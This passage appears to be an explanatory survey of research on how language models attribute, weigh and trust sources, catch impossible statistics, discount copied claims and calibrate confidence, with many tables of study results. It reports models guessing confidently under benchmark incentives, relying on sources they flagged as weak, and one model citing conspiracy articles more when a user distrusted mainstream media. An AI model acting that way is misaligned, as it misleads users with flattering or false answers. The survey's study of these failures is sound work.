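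Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Placing the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of the document, added less text but hardly worked on the test documents. Placing it at the end worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before naming it, but this makes every answer longer. The method also needed several shuffled copies of each document, and it did worse on documents with more facts. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by applying the method only to sources that a developer already considers reliable, such as Wikipedia.

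Outside such experiments, a claim rarely has just one source document. *DebugLM* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model to name the dataset, rather than the document, that an answer draws on. With five datasets, a model with eight billion weights named the right one 96% of the time on average. But a separate, much smaller model that classified finished answers by dataset was right 98% of the time. Since the subject and style of an answer are enough to identify its dataset, a high score does not show that the model has stored where its information came from.

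*DataDignity* (2026) offers a stricter test of methods that trace answers to documents. It uses 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so a model can't have learned their contents elsewhere. It also adds decoys that resemble the right article but don't support the answer, which should mislead a method that only matches subjects or wording.

A developer who needs citations today would do better to keep the documents in a searchable index and have the model look them up. This avoids retraining, but Khalifa and colleagues point out that a model may cite a document it has looked up while answering from its weights.

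## Weighing conflicting sources when answering

A model can weigh documents separately when it looks them up, which it can hardly do when it is trained on them. To do this well, the model has to recognize what kind of source each document is, check whether the content makes sense, discount copies, and adjust its answer accordingly. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models could often recognize a weak source or an impossible figure when asked about it directly, but relied on it anyway when answering a question.

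### Checking the speaker and checking the message

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues gave that name to the mental abilities that protect people from being misinformed. In their view, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust and helps make ordinary trust possible. People can walk calmly through a crowded street because they all watch one another a little and pay closer attention when somebody moves oddly. Similarly, they argue, hearers trust a statement tentatively in order to understand it, but accept it only if they are vigilant and find no reason to doubt it.

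Vigilance toward the speaker concerns their competence and benevolence, which are close to the competence and sincerity that Fricker wants hearers to judge. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints, but a less reliable one when she is selling a print. Vigilance toward the message involves comparing it with the few beliefs that came to mind while the hearer was understanding it, since nobody can check a statement against everything they know. If the statement conflicts with one of those beliefs, the hearer has to revise either that belief or their trust in the speaker, as Anna did when her acquaintance endorsed the claim about vaccines.

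A model can check both the speaker and the message, but it has less information about the speaker when that speaker is another model. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that a chatbot's answer has no speaker whose interests a reader could weigh, and that no reputation depends on that particular claim. The paper is about human readers, but a model that reads machine-written web pages has the same difficulty and must rely more on checking the message.

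Copying is a relation between speakers, so a hearer could judge each speaker and each message well and still mistake one witness's account, repeated by two others, for three independent accounts. ANR's *T-ERC*, which describes a French research project on vigilance in people, therefore treats telling dependent sources from independent ones as a separate mechanism.

### Recognizing what kind of source it is

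Models judge the quality of sources fairly well when asked. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. The documents imitated seven kinds of source, from the Encyclopedia Britannica and the New York Times down to fan fiction, the message board 4chan and unsigned conspiratorial rants, and carried matching labels. Every model in the study could correctly say which of these sources were better than others.

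Schuster, Gautam and Markert looked instead for preferences that show up in behavior. In *Whose Facts Win?*, they gave 13 open models two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source. The researchers measured how much the names changed the probability of an answer:

preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A without sources)

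The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2024 and early 2025. Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the models usually gave the same ranking more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they reversed it. A developer who only asks a model which sources are credible will therefore sometimes misjudge which ones it favors when answering.

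Since these sources were invented, the experiment cannot show whether the preferences are correct. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on 132 real news sites that other researchers had already scored for reliability. The models' own ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with those scores, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 would mean no relation, so the models had a rough idea of which sites were reliable.

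A single score per site also ignores differences between subjects, and Ashkinaze and colleagues note that nobody has scores for every combination of source and subject. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) starts from this limitation. It gives fictional informants identical records, then tests whether a record counts for less when the informant gives a spiritual explanation for an event instead of a natural one.

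### Checking the content

A source can look respectable and still report something impossible. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice this. They wrote a sound description of a study, then changed only the statistics, to values the study could not have produced. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

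| Subject | Impossible statistic | Why it is impossible | How often models named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | A 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers | That sample gives an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7% | 95–100% |
| Disease prevalence | A correlation of 0.97 between sewage measurements and clinical cases | Errors in the measurements limit the correlation to about 0.75 | 20–97% |
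| Advertising | A p-value of 0.00003 from a trial in 14 regions, seven of them with the advertising | There are only 3,432 ways to choose the seven, so the p-value is at least 0.0003 | 0–23% |

A confidence interval is the range of values compatible with the data, and a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance. The retention error can be found with one line of arithmetic: the half-width of the interval should be about 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400), or 1.7 percentage points, but the report gives 0.03. All six models caught this error, but hardly any caught the advertising error. Because the instructions asked for a statistical review, the models also criticized every valid claim they saw. The figures therefore count only reviews that named the specific flaw.

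Pradhan and Goley then put the same claims into a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed, and asked each model for an estimate. They measured the influence of one source, an analyst, like this:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

The influence score is 0 for a model that follows the others and 1 for a model that follows the analyst. In one thread, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval. Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, but still gave the analyst significant weight and planned to estimate 52% to 55%. Its influence score would be between 0.8 and 0.9.

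When the analyst was the only dissenter, adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased the analyst's influence. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much. A careful reader would give the impossible statistics no extra weight and would probably trust the analyst less for reporting them. Jargon from an unrelated field had almost no effect, so the models responded to whether the passage read like a competent analysis rather than to technical language in general.

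The reasoning that the Claude models wrote before answering shows that in the thread they mostly didn't check the claim, and when they did, they often endorsed it anyway. In the retention scenario, Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time it reviewed the claim alone. In the thread, it questioned the statistic in 15% of cases, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the analyst. It therefore noticed the problem and withheld its endorsement in only about 5% of cases, compared with about 15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Haiku 4.5.

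Evidence from inside the two open models supports this. Simple decoding programs could use a model's internal activity to tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the model read the claim alone, but they did little better than chance when it read the whole thread. (They might have missed a more complicated signal.) Pradhan and Goley suggest that training does little to reward checking statistics, because those in published text are nearly always consistent with the study they describe.

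### Discounting copies

The earlier bridge example showed how completely copying can change what nine agreeing pages are worth. Schuster and colleagues found that their models responded to the number of times a claim appeared on the page more than to the number of people making it. They set one government source against social media users in three ways:

- Two users each had their own copy of the same table. Preferences shifted toward the users by an average of 34 percentage points, and all 13 models now preferred them to the government.
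- One table named both users in its heading. Preferences shifted by only 6 points, and the models kept their preference for the government.
- One user's table appeared twice. Preferences shifted by 30 points, and the users' side won again, although there was still only one user.

Seeing the text again influenced the model almost as much without a second witness as with one. A second witness added little if the text was not repeated. Repeating an unsourced claim could also outweigh a named source. Telling the model to assess credibility and ignore mere repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

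Retraining worked better, although the researchers tried it on only one small model, Gemma-3-4B. They kept a frozen copy as the teacher and trained another copy, the student, on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables. Each pair came in two versions, U without repetition and R with one table repeated. The loss was

0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The larger term trains the student to answer the repeated version as the teacher answered the unrepeated one, and the smaller term keeps its other preferences in place. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government source from 45.9 points to 9.55, a cut of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.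 The training used newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source the model had not trained on.

A model that learns to ignore every repeated table will sometimes ignore real corroboration, a drawback of the method that the test could not reveal. A second social media user who posts the same table may have copied it or may be an independent witness, and nothing in these tables distinguished the two.

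*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios about matters such as where a package was or who had a permission. In one comparison, two messengers delivered the same report, and the text made clear whether they were passing on a single observation or two separate ones. Making the observations separate changed the choices of GPT-5.4 by 75 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 59, GPT-6 Sol by 42 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 27. Adding a second messenger for the same observation changed each model's choices by less than 10 points. These four models therefore discounted copies to some degree when the text made the copying explicit.

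GPT-6 Sol behaved differently in another part of the same study, which varied the sources' independence, their past records and the quality of the current evidence together. Independence changed its choices there by only 0.7 points, compared with 70.2 for GPT-5.4. This is probably because the sources' records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points, leaving very few cases for independence to decide. A single figure for how much copying between sources affects a model's choices can therefore be badly misleading.

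### Letting the judgment change the answer

Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models three tasks using their imitation documents, and each task included a warning to discard untrustworthy sources. The figures below show how often the models failed when the poor source was fan fiction.

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question that only the fan fiction covers | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
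| Choose between contradictory figures in the fan fiction and Britannica | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Summarize the subject from both documents | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

Source quality helped OpenAI's o3 choose between conflicting answers, but it didn't stop o3 from using a bad source that nothing contradicted. The model almost always chose Britannica over the fan fiction when the two disagreed, so it could tell them apart. When it had only the fan fiction, it gave the story's figure as its answer, although the instructions told it to say "I don't know". In the summaries, where the documents contained different facts that didn't conflict, it used the story about half the time.

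Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on two of the tasks, but its reasoning sometimes drifted. In one case it first described a fan fiction document as creative writing that needed corroboration, then drafted a sentence hinting at a grant program that existed only in the story, and finally named the program.

The scoring makes some cautious answers look credulous. In the task with contradictory figures, answering "I don't know" or giving both figures counted as a failure. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated this task with real news articles after inserting conflicting details into them, such as the color of someone's shirt. Gemini failed 24% of the time and answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so most of its failures seem to have been refusals to choose. It sometimes explained that Reuters was the more trustworthy source but still declined to answer. That is also a failure to use what it recognized, though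 it is less harmful than repeating a falsehood.

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Bigger models within a family were not reliably better, but "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did better than the others. Tests of later models suggest that some now rely heavily on source quality, while others still hardly use it.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models up to GPT-5 had made little progress in favoring reliable news sites. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a certain news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The size of the model's revision correlated at only 0.03 with the site's reliability, compared with 0.07 for its popularity. Presenting the figure as a search result instead of a claim from the user made no real difference in the two models they checked. Newer and larger models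 were better at moving toward true figures and away from false ones, but no better at favoring reliable sites.

The problem was partly that the models knew the sites imperfectly and partly that they didn't fully use what they knew. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site first, the correlation between the revisions and the models' own ratings was 0.46, where 1 would mean full use of the ratings. The correlation between the revisions and the sites' actual reliability was still only 0.09. A model that followed its ratings perfectly would have raised that correlation to only about 0.41, because the ratings were rough.

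The clearest separation of recognition from use comes from Zhang and colleagues. Two sources made opposite claims. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. The researchers asked in one conversation which source had the better record, and in another which claim the evidence supported. They then exchanged the two records and left everything else unchanged. The effect is the change in how often the model chose claim B:

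effect = P(chooses B when B's source has the better record) − P(chooses B when A's source has it)

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
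| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

All these models could identify the better source nearly every time, but Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice and GPT-6 Sol always did. The Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the commercial models ran at their providers' usual settings, which may explain some of the gap. The order of the reports also shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, even though the order was not evidence of which claim was true.

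How much weight a model gives to source quality can also depend on the user. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of six recent models, found that Claude Opus 5.5 cited misinformation or conspiracy articles in 24% of answers, and in 54% when its memory recorded that the user distrusted mainstream media. The three OpenAI models never cited them. Citing an article does not necessarily mean endorsing it, but the user's distrust was not evidence of whether those articles were accurate.

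### Why influence is not accuracy

GPT-6 Sol's 100 points are what a good reasoner should get on this test. If the records are taken at face value, the source that was right seven times out of eight multiplies the odds of its claim by 7, and the one that was right four times out of eight leaves them unchanged. The better source's claim is then 88% likely to be true, so a model that has to choose should always choose it, though 12% of those choices would be wrong. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the test measured only how much the sources' records changed the model's choice.

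Always following the source with the best record would be a mistake elsewhere. Suppose that three independent sources, each right 75% of the time, contradict one source that is right seven times in eight. The three multiply the odds of their claim by 3³ = 27, and the single source divides them by 7. If the claim started at even odds, it is now 79% likely to be true, but a model that always followed the best individual record would reject it. Zhang and colleagues warn that relying more on a cue need not improve decisions.

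To produce the figures in their experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues multiplied each correct answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3 and assigned the result to a site without regard to the site's reliability. As a result, good sites were wrong as often as bad ones in their data. A model that trusted the good sites more would have scored higher on their measure of source use without becoming more accurate. It is still reasonable to want models to trust good sites more, because reliability does predict accuracy outside the experiment.

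When a source's track record is misleading, a model that responds to it more strongly can be less accurate. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) told four models which answer a source favored and how often that source was right. The favored answer was always wrong. The table shows how often the models adopted it.

| Model | Source described as 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
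| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma's answers varied most with the source's stated reliability, and it made the most errors when that figure was 90%. Following the source that often might have been sensible if the figure had been accurate. Qwen followed the source about a quarter of the time regardless of its stated reliability, which would be hard to justify however the source was described.

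Some advice should have no influence. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) used questions with four options and told two reasoning models that a predictor was right 25% of the time and otherwise picked evenly among the three wrong options. Such a predictor is equally likely to name any option, whichever one is right, so its advice has a likelihood ratio of 1. Both models nevertheless moved toward the predictor's choice, even when the predictor was never right. Merely mentioning an answer seems to make it more attractive, much as repeating a table did.

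### Making source quality count

Zhang and colleagues tried to increase the influence of source records without adding evidence. In two Qwen models with 27 billion weights, restating the relevant facts just before the question helped, and adding a general rule for weighing those facts helped much more. Arranging the same facts as an orderly record had little effect on its own.

| Effect of exchanging the records | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
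|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 1.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Facts restated in prose | 25.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Facts arranged as a record | 25.2 points | 17.8 points |
| Record plus a weighing rule | 64.4 points | 65.0 points |

A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, stayed below one point throughout. When a trusted record settled the question, all three models were right every time, with or without these additions. The additions therefore did not reduce accuracy in easy cases, but the study does not show that they improved it in hard ones.

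Asking a model to rate a source before revising its answer also helped in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment. Telling the models to weigh old and new evidence like a Bayesian made them favor reliable sources more, but they also revised too much and abandoned more correct answers.

Warnings can make a model distrust everything. Pradhan and Goley tested three warnings. The first told models to think critically and had almost no effect. The second told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and the third was a checklist that named the errors Pradhan and Goley had planted. The table shows the analyst's influence without a warning and with the checklist.

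| Model | Impossible statistics: no warning | Impossible: checklist | Valid statistics: no warning | Valid: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the prompts produced only blanket skepticism, not selective judgment. That seems slightly unfair to the stronger models, since with the checklist, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 lost much more trust in the impossible statistics than in the valid ones. But developers usually can't list the errors in advance. With the more realistic instruction to verify the statistics, Sonnet 4.5 lost slightly more trust in the valid statistics than in the impossible ones, and GPT-5.4 lost almost as much trust in the valid ones as in the impossible ones. Anyone who adds such an instruction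 should measure how it affects the model's trust in valid evidence.

### Measuring whether an answer admits disagreement

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle a question, and a good answer has to acknowledge the conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to measure this. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and compares each claim with each document, marking it as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. Two scores follow:

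- The count score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- The ratio score is the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents divided by supporting and contradicting documents together.

Lower is better for both scores. Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everybody and two describe exceptions such as severe allergies. The claim that everyone should get vaccinated has two documents on each side, so it counts as a conflict and has a ratio of 0.5. The claim that most people should, with exceptions for severe allergies, counts as supported by all four documents because partial support is enough, so its ratio is 0. An answer that takes the exceptions into account therefore scores better. Both scores are needed because a claim that every document contradicts does not count as a conflict but has a ratio of 1.

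Liu and colleagues had three models write 100 reports each from documents that disagreed. About half the claims conflicted with some document, and instructions to hedge barely helped. The count score for GPT-5.4-Mini fell from 0.513 to 0.504 with a short instruction and to 0.502 with detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.539 to 0.520 with the short instruction but rose to 0.558 with the detailed rules.

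That rise may come from a flaw in the measure. The detailed rules told models to attribute information, and when a sentence gives conflicting figures from two sources, the measure may split it into two claims, each contradicted by the other source. An answer that reports a disagreement accurately could then score worse than a vague one.

ConflictScore also treats all documents as equally reliable, so one conspiracy site can make a well-established fact count as disputed. Liu and colleagues gave models the detected conflicts and let them revise their answers to TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Accuracy rose by between 1 and 4 points, and the models corrected far more answers than they spoiled. But one model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling gum, not chewing it, and then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted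 it. ConflictScore is useful for finding answers that hide a disagreement, but it doesn't measure which side deserves more weight.

### Testing recognition and use separately

A developer who wants to know why a model mishandles sources can combine the best features of these experiments:

1. Write questions with known answers, and give each one several documents with stated sources and track records. Make the errors match the records, so that a source with seven of eight right is wrong about one time in eight. Accuracy will then reward sensible trust.
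2. In separate conversations, ask which source has the better record, whether a statistic is possible, and which reports share an origin. Include valid statistics, since a model that objects to everything would otherwise seem perceptive. Include equal records too, because Qwen3.5-27B could rank unequal ones almost perfectly but never recognized a tie.
3. In a new conversation, ask the question itself. Then change one feature at a time: exchange the records, replace a valid statistic with an impossible one, or replace an independent report with a copy. Reprint a document and reverse the order as well, neither of which should matter.
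4. Measure these changes for all the questions, and again for only those where the model recognized the relevant feature. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of exchanging records stayed at 0.7 points, so poor recognition could not explain it.
5. Compare the answers with the truth, and with what Bayes' rule gives for the stated records.
6. Add questions for which the only source is worthless, where the model should decline to answer or make the weakness of the source plain.

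Zhang and colleagues used 300 scenarios in their main comparisons, which typically left an uncertainty of about five points either way, so a much smaller test would miss modest effects.

If the model fails the recognition questions, it needs better information about its sources or a tool that checks figures. If it passes them but its answers don't change, restating the records with a weighing rule is easy to try before retraining. If its answers change but become no more accurate, it is giving the evidence the wrong weight, and making it more responsive could do harm. After any of these repairs, the developer should rerun the questions with good sources and valid statistics to check that the model still relies on them.

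## Setting confidence when the evidence is other people's word

After weighing its sources, a model still has to decide whether to answer and how firmly. Its stated confidence should match how often it is right. Training on text does not guarantee this, and most tests of models reward answering even when the answer is little more than a guess.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims made with that confidence are true. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five at 80% confidence and five at 60%. If it gets four of the first five right and three of the other five, it is perfectly calibrated on these questions. If it had stated 95% confidence in all ten answers and got the same seven right, it would have been overconfident by 25 percentage points.

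A model can be well calibrated without being very useful. If it gave 70% for each of ten answers and got seven right, its confidence would match its record, but the user couldn't tell which answers most needed checking. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who announces the average yearly chance of rain every day. Ten questions are also far too few to test calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model that gives 70% for each answer will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time.

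### Matching the text or matching the world

Kalai and Vempala use "calibration" in a different sense. They call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear in about that share of naturally occurring language, whether or not the information is true.

If 80% of the pages on a question repeat a myth and 20% correct it, a perfect predictor of those pages gives the myth a probability of 80%, as with the painting's two dates. The predictor is calibrated to the text, but anyone who reads the 80% as confidence that the myth is true will be misled. It would happen to be calibrated to the world as well if the majority of pages were right on eight out of ten questions with that split, but on ten popular misconceptions the majority would be right on none. Copying can further widen the gap between how often a claim appears and how likely it is to be true.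 Nine out of ten pages gave 1931 for the bridge, but if all nine had copied one page, the probability of that year was only 11%.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. One of its 817 questions asks what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which suggested that models would repeat myths more faithfully as they got better at predicting text.

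Post-training has since raised scores considerably. Meta reported in 2023 that it raised the largest Llama 2 model's score from 50% to 64%. OpenAI reported the same year that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before post-training but much better afterwards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also credit post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' output.

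High scores on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA are now weak evidence that a model is truthful. Alex Turner showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that simple rules about the wording of the options could score 79.6% without using the question. Still, the fear that larger models would repeat famous myths more often has not come true. Developers can train a model not to repeat a myth once somebody has identified it, but that doesn't help with widespread falsehoods that nobody has noticed.

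### Facts that appear only once

A model can also make things up even when every writer it learned from told the truth. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain assumptions, a model must produce them at a predictable rate after pretraining and before any further training.

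Imagine a training set of a billion statements about people's birthdays, all true, in which 20% of the statements concern someone who appears nowhere else in the set. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take one statement out at random. There is a 20% chance that the rest of the set contains nothing about that person. About 20% of new statements from the same kind of text should therefore also concern people the model has never read about. (This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.)
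2. A model that is calibrated to the text will state birthdays for such people about as often as the text does.
3. The model has no way to work out the dates. For each person one date is right and 364 are wrong, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

The model's error rate on birthdays will therefore be about 20% or more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

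error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated to the text. For the birthdays, with δ at zero, the bound is 18.9%. With a million statements it would be only 7.7%, and with ten thousand it would be negative and so tell us nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model makes hardly any more errors than s, so calibration to the text doesn't force a higher rate than this.

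The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text answers. Real conditions are worse in all three respects, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors as a result. The proof also assumes that the right answers follow no pattern, so it covers facts such as birthdays but not arithmetic or grammar, which a model can learn from rules. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the original bound becomes vacuous when the corpus is large enough, without a further assumption about the probabilities of the facts.

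The bound is also of little use for facts that appear many times. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they have invented a great many references, even though most books and articles appear on several websites and reading lists. The theorem gives no reason to expect this. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Hallucination is not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain, as OpenAI stresses in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be poorly calibrated to ordinary text, where an obituary gives a date of birth rather than admitting ignorance, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants the truth.

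A model has to stop matching the text in order to abstain on unknown birthdays, but it could still be calibrated in the everyday sense, being right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. Both Kalai and Vempala and the 2025 paper reprint charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Those charts compare confidence with correct answers, which Kalai and Vempala note is not the kind of calibration their theorem concerns.

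### When an answer is worth giving

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore gets its best expected score by always guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so the tests influence how models behave.

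The remedy is to charge for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Choose a threshold t, the confidence above which an answer is welcome. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected scores for 1932 as the year the bridge opened, at 60% confidence (if the nine pages go back to three independent originals) and at 89% (if they all copy one page).

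| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 89% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model should answer at 89% and abstain at 60%. At 0.9 it should abstain in both cases.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. They tested the effect of penalties with a simple safeguard on the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention a penalty.

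| Model | Right: single answer | Right: with safeguard | Wrong: single answer | Wrong: with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and seven fewer right ones per hundred questions, so the safeguard looks harmful if only right answers are counted. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

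Asking a model the same question twice and keeping only answers that agree filters out most random guesses, because they rarely match. Two random guesses at a birthday agree about once in 365 tries. The check doesn't filter out myths, and it can increase their share of the answers that remain. If a model gives the myth with probability 80% and the truth with probability 20%, two answers agree on the myth 64% of the time and on the truth 4% of the time. Of the answers that pass the check, 94% are then false, up from 80% without it. Both answers come from the same weights, so they aren't independent sources, just as two copies of a web page aren't.

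Models have some ability to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was wrong much more often when its confidence was low. When the instructions stated no threshold, it tended to abstain only if its confidence fell below about 39%. Under the scoring rule above, that cutoff would be sensible if a wrong answer lost 0.63 points, which is a low penalty for a falsehood in most settings. The model abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold, but its own confidence influenced its decisions only about two-thirds as much as the threshold did.

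### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, which reports for each model what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that were not correct

A model that abstains whenever it would have been wrong scores 0%, and one that always answers scores 100%. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can therefore be among the leaders without guessing often.

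The name "hallucination rate" is a little misleading, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all the answers it gives. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly, gets 59% of the rest wrong, and declines the others. About 20% of the answers it gives are false. Another model answers only 20% correctly, gets 20% of the rest wrong, and declines the others. Its hallucination rate is far lower, but 44% of the answers it gives are false. A user therefore needs both the hallucination rate and the share of questions the model answers correctly. The measure also can't separate a wild guess from a falsehood that the model learned from its sources, with nothing to suggest it was wrong.

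### How much evidence lies behind a probability

Two equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence. If two people start with no opinion about a coin, each should predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing k heads in n tosses. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should therefore both give heads a probability of 50%. If the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the first person should move to 70% and the second only to 57%. Calibration does not measure this difference in evidence, because it compares outcomes only with the probabilities stated at the time.

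In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight models gave an existing belief relative to new tosses. A belief based on 64 tosses should carry as much weight as 64 new ones, whether the model has read the whole sequence or only the totals. When nine open models answered directly, they gave the sequence the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the totals the weight of 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Three models that wrote out their reasoning first gave both the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, because they wrote down the old and new counts and added them.

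In other trials the model read only a report. A source stated the probability of heads, and the text added that checks had found the source's earlier forecasts accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. In half of these trials the text also said that the source had based its estimate on observations, but not how many there were or what they showed. Readers of testimony, too, often know that there was some evidence but not how much.

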